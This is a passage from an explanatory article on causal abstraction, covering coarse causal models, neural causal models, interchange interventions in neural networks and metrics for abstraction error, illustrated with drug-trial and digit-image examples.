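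In the example of the two-dose cancer drug, suppose we record only whether patients took both doses and whether they recovered, and the diagram allows for a hidden influence on both treatment and recovery. Of all patients, 34% took both doses, and 29% took both and recovered. We don't know how the other 66% would have done with both doses. If everyone took both doses, the recovery rate would be 0.29 + 0.66 = 0.95 if all of that 66% recovered, and 0.29 if none of them did. Xia and Bareinboim construct a model for each case, and both models fit the data and the diagram, although the true rate is 0.5.

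Adding wealth to the coarse model solves the problem. Within each wealth group, no hidden factor affects both the doses and recovery, so the patients who took both doses recover at the same rate as the whole group would if everyone in it took both. That rate is 0.9 for wealthy patients and 0.1 for poor ones. Since the groups are equally large, these average to 0.5, which is the true rate.

With wealth included, we can also answer some counterfactual questions. For instance, how many of the patients who didn't take both doses would have recovered if they had? About 73% of them are poor and 27% are wealthy, so the share is

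0.73 × 0.1 + 0.27 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32

which matches the detailed model.

But we still can't tell how often the drug prevented recovery. Wealthy patients who took both doses and didn't recover make up 3.2% of all patients, and poor ones make up 1.8%, for a total of 5%. Among all wealthy patients, 10% wouldn't recover with both doses and 10% would recover without them. These groups could overlap completely, partly or not at all, so anywhere from none to all of the 3.2% would have recovered without the drug. Among all poor patients, 90% wouldn't recover with both doses and 10% would recover without them, so at most one in nine of the 1.8% would have recovered without the drug. The drug therefore prevented recovery in anywhere from 0% to 68% of the patients who took both doses and didn't recover. In the detailed model, the share is 64%.

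The question about blame differs because it uses the outcome of each patient's choice as well as the choice. The answer therefore depends on how two outcomes are related in the same person, which this diagram does not specify.

### Are the cells right?

Besides the diagram, Xia and Bareinboim's result requires the cells to satisfy the abstract invariance condition, under which detailed states with the same coarse description have the same coarse effects. They prove that without some knowledge of the detailed equations, the only grouping guaranteed to satisfy this condition is the one that keeps every detailed value separate. For example, 20 grams of protein and 20 grams of carbohydrate each contain 80 calories. If only protein affected body mass, a model that recorded only calories would merge meals with different effects.

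Data can help with a weaker version of the condition, which covers only interventions. Krzysztof Chalupka and colleagues group images by the probability of an outcome. They prove that if we group images by the probabilities we observe, we almost never have to split the groups when we consider interventions instead. This can justify using a grouping to predict the effects of interventions, but not to answer counterfactual questions, because two interventions can produce an outcome equally often but in different people.

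### Neural causal models

A neural causal model replaces each equation with a neural network and uses a causal diagram to determine each network's inputs. To check whether a question is identifiable, Xia and Bareinboim train two such models to reproduce the coarse data, one giving the highest possible answer to the question and the other the lowest. If the two answers match, they are correct; otherwise, the method returns a failure. In the drug example without wealth, perfectly trained models would give 0.95 and 0.29.

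Xia and Bareinboim's first experiment, from 2024, used simulated data from the restaurant study to estimate how a dish affects the chance of being overweight. The raw data encoded the restaurant with 32 numbers and the dish with another 32. They compared three models. One used the raw data, one used the same data rescaled to between 0 and 1, and one used three yes-or-no variables for an unhealthy dish, a high calorie count and being overweight. Over 1,000 training iterations, only the model with yes-or-no variables closed the gap between the highest and lowest answers. It also estimated the effect with much smaller errors.

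That experiment concerns an intervention, while a second one includes a counterfactual. It uses coloured images of handwritten digits, in which most zeros are red and most fives are cyan. The question is what the fives would have looked like if they had been zeros. Changing the digit doesn't change the colour, so the right answer is mostly cyan zeros. An image generator with no causal structure did not distinguish this question from a request for ordinary zeros. A neural causal model that worked directly on pixels produced some images that still looked like fives. The best results came from a model that first learned a more convenient encoding of the images.

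In 2025, Xia and Bareinboim repeated this test with projected abstractions, which allow the coarse model to lose information. The earlier method needed an encoding with 16 numbers and produced poor images when the encoding was a single yes-or-no value. The new method produced good images even from that single value because it fills in the missing details at random.

This makes the images weak evidence about individual cases. A thin, slanted five could become a thick, upright zero, and the batch would still have the right colours. The diagram can also settle the question, since the question is about fives as a group and not about how one image would have changed.

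Another experiment from 2025 shows what happens when the diagram is wrong. In its images, odd digits are red 90% of the time, and even digits are blue 90% of the time. Blue images are light 70% of the time, and red images are light 30% of the time. A label names the colour and is wrong 10% of the time. The coarse model records the digit, whether the image is light or dark, and the label, but not the colour. Xia and Bareinboim ask how likely the label is to be "red" if the digit is 0 and we make the image light.

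From these numbers, the correct answer is about 14%, because most light zeros are blue. But in a diagram where the digit affects the label only through the shade, the answer must be the same for every digit. If such a model matches the overall frequencies, its answer is 34%. Across ten trials, this model's errors didn't shrink as the data grew. Adding an arrow from digit to label fixed the problem, and the corrected coarse model was also more accurate than one trained on the full images.

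These methods depend on large enough networks and successful training. Xia and Bareinboim note that training is never perfect in practice and leave open how large the resulting errors can be.

### Running the same case twice

We can run a computer program twice on the same input and change one internal value the second time, which we can't do with a patient. The input is the whole context unless the program uses random numbers, in which case we also have to save and reuse those. Two runs would be enough to tell whether a simulated patient from the two-coin example follows model A or model B, because reversing the treatment changes the outcome only in model B.

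Researchers who study neural networks use a test of this kind called an interchange intervention. They run a network on one input, the source, and record some of its internal values. They then run it on another input, the base, and replace the corresponding values with the recorded ones. If a coarse model describes the network correctly, the matching replacement in the coarse model should change that model's output in the same way.

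*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, includes a small circuit that we can use as an example. It has four inputs, each 0 or 1. One internal variable records whether the first two inputs match, and another records whether the last two match. The output is 1 if these variables are equal, meaning that both pairs match or neither does.

A neural network with eight hidden units implements the circuit. One unit computes the first input minus the second, another computes the second minus the first, and both replace negative results with 0. Their values are equal exactly when the first two inputs match, so together the two units form a cell.

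| Run | Inputs | First pair matches? | Second pair matches? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| source | 1, 0, 1, 1 | no | yes | 0 |
| base | 0, 0, 1, 0 | yes | no | 0 |
| base, with the first cell's values from the source | 0, 0, 1, 0 | no | no | 1 |

The circuit predicts the change in the last row. If the network's output didn't change, that single case would refute the circuit as a description of the network. We don't need to compare probabilities, since every run has a known context.

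A passed test covers only the inputs and variables we tried. This circuit has 16 possible inputs, so we could try all 256 combinations of base and source for each cell. For a network that processes images, we could try only a tiny fraction of the combinations.

Interchange interventions also use only values that some input produces. The two units in the first cell are never both 1, because the two differences have opposite signs. Forcing both to 1 would make them equal, which we would normally read as a match, but the network would behave as if the first two inputs differed. The circuit is still a constructive abstraction by the paper's definition, because the definition doesn't require it to cover states that no input can produce.

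Rerunning a program also gives us information only about the program. If a hospital simulates its patients, it can find out what would have happened to a simulated patient, but not whether the real patient would have responded the same way.

### Measuring partial agreement

Real abstractions are rarely exact, so researchers also measure how far two models are from agreeing. *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings* defines a separate abstraction error for each layer of causal questions. The error is the largest distance, over all choices of coarse variables, between the distribution we get by translating before we answer the question and the one we get by translating afterward. An error of zero on a layer means the models are consistent on that layer, but the paper applies the definition only to observations and interventions.

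*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (July 2026) tests more than thirty ways of scoring a coarse model. It uses ten systems with known coarse descriptions, including a gas, a predator-prey population, and a computer processor, and creates wrong descriptions by altering the models or the maps between them. Scores that compared only observed behaviour, or only how outputs respond to inputs, did not reliably distinguish correct descriptions from wrong ones. The best scores compared the models under interventions.

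A newly proposed score, the causal abstraction error, averages the disagreement between the detailed and coarse models over randomly chosen interventions. It includes interventions on detailed variables that the coarse model leaves out, since these shouldn't affect anything the coarse model describes. In six experiments with subtle flaws, only this score detected the flaws in all six. Without the interventions on omitted variables, it missed two. The share of interchange interventions that a model passes detected only two of the six, partly because it checks only the output, not the variables in between.

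About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the wrong descriptions, but rare errors take more. In one test, a small network ranks the numbers in a list, and the wrong description fails only when the first number is the smallest. With random lists of 15 numbers, this happens one time in 15, and the researchers calculate that reliable detection takes about 38 interventions. If a description failed in one case in a thousand, we would need about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

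The study doesn't establish how well the score measures agreement about counterfactuals when the coarse model involves chance. All the coarse models in its benchmark are deterministic. The simulated gas involves chance, but the researchers drew new random numbers for each run, so they compared distributions instead of matched cases. They leave the matched comparison to future work.

### Zero error on interventions

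An interventional score can miss large disagreements about counterfactuals. Suppose a treatment has no effect on any patient, and 30% die with or without it. A coarse model in which the treatment kills 30% of patients and saves another 30% would still give the correct death rates with and without treatment.

| Type of patient | Correct share | Share in the coarse model |
|---|---|---|
| dies either way | 30% | 0% |
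| dies only if treated | 0% | 30% |
| dies only if untreated | 0% | 30% |
| lives either way | 70% | 40% |

The death rate is 30% under either option in both models, so the interventional error is zero. We can measure the counterfactual error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the two columns, which is a standard distance between distributions. This gives (0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6, on a scale from 0 to 1.

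A low counterfactual error can be misleading when the outcome is rare. If we replace 30% with 1% throughout, the error falls to 0.02, because 98% of patients live either way in the coarse model and 99% do in reality. But in reality every treated patient who dies would also have died without the treatment, while in the coarse model all of them would have lived. The error among patients who died after treatment is therefore as large as it can be. We would have to measure the error in this group to find out whether a model is good enough for judgments of blame.
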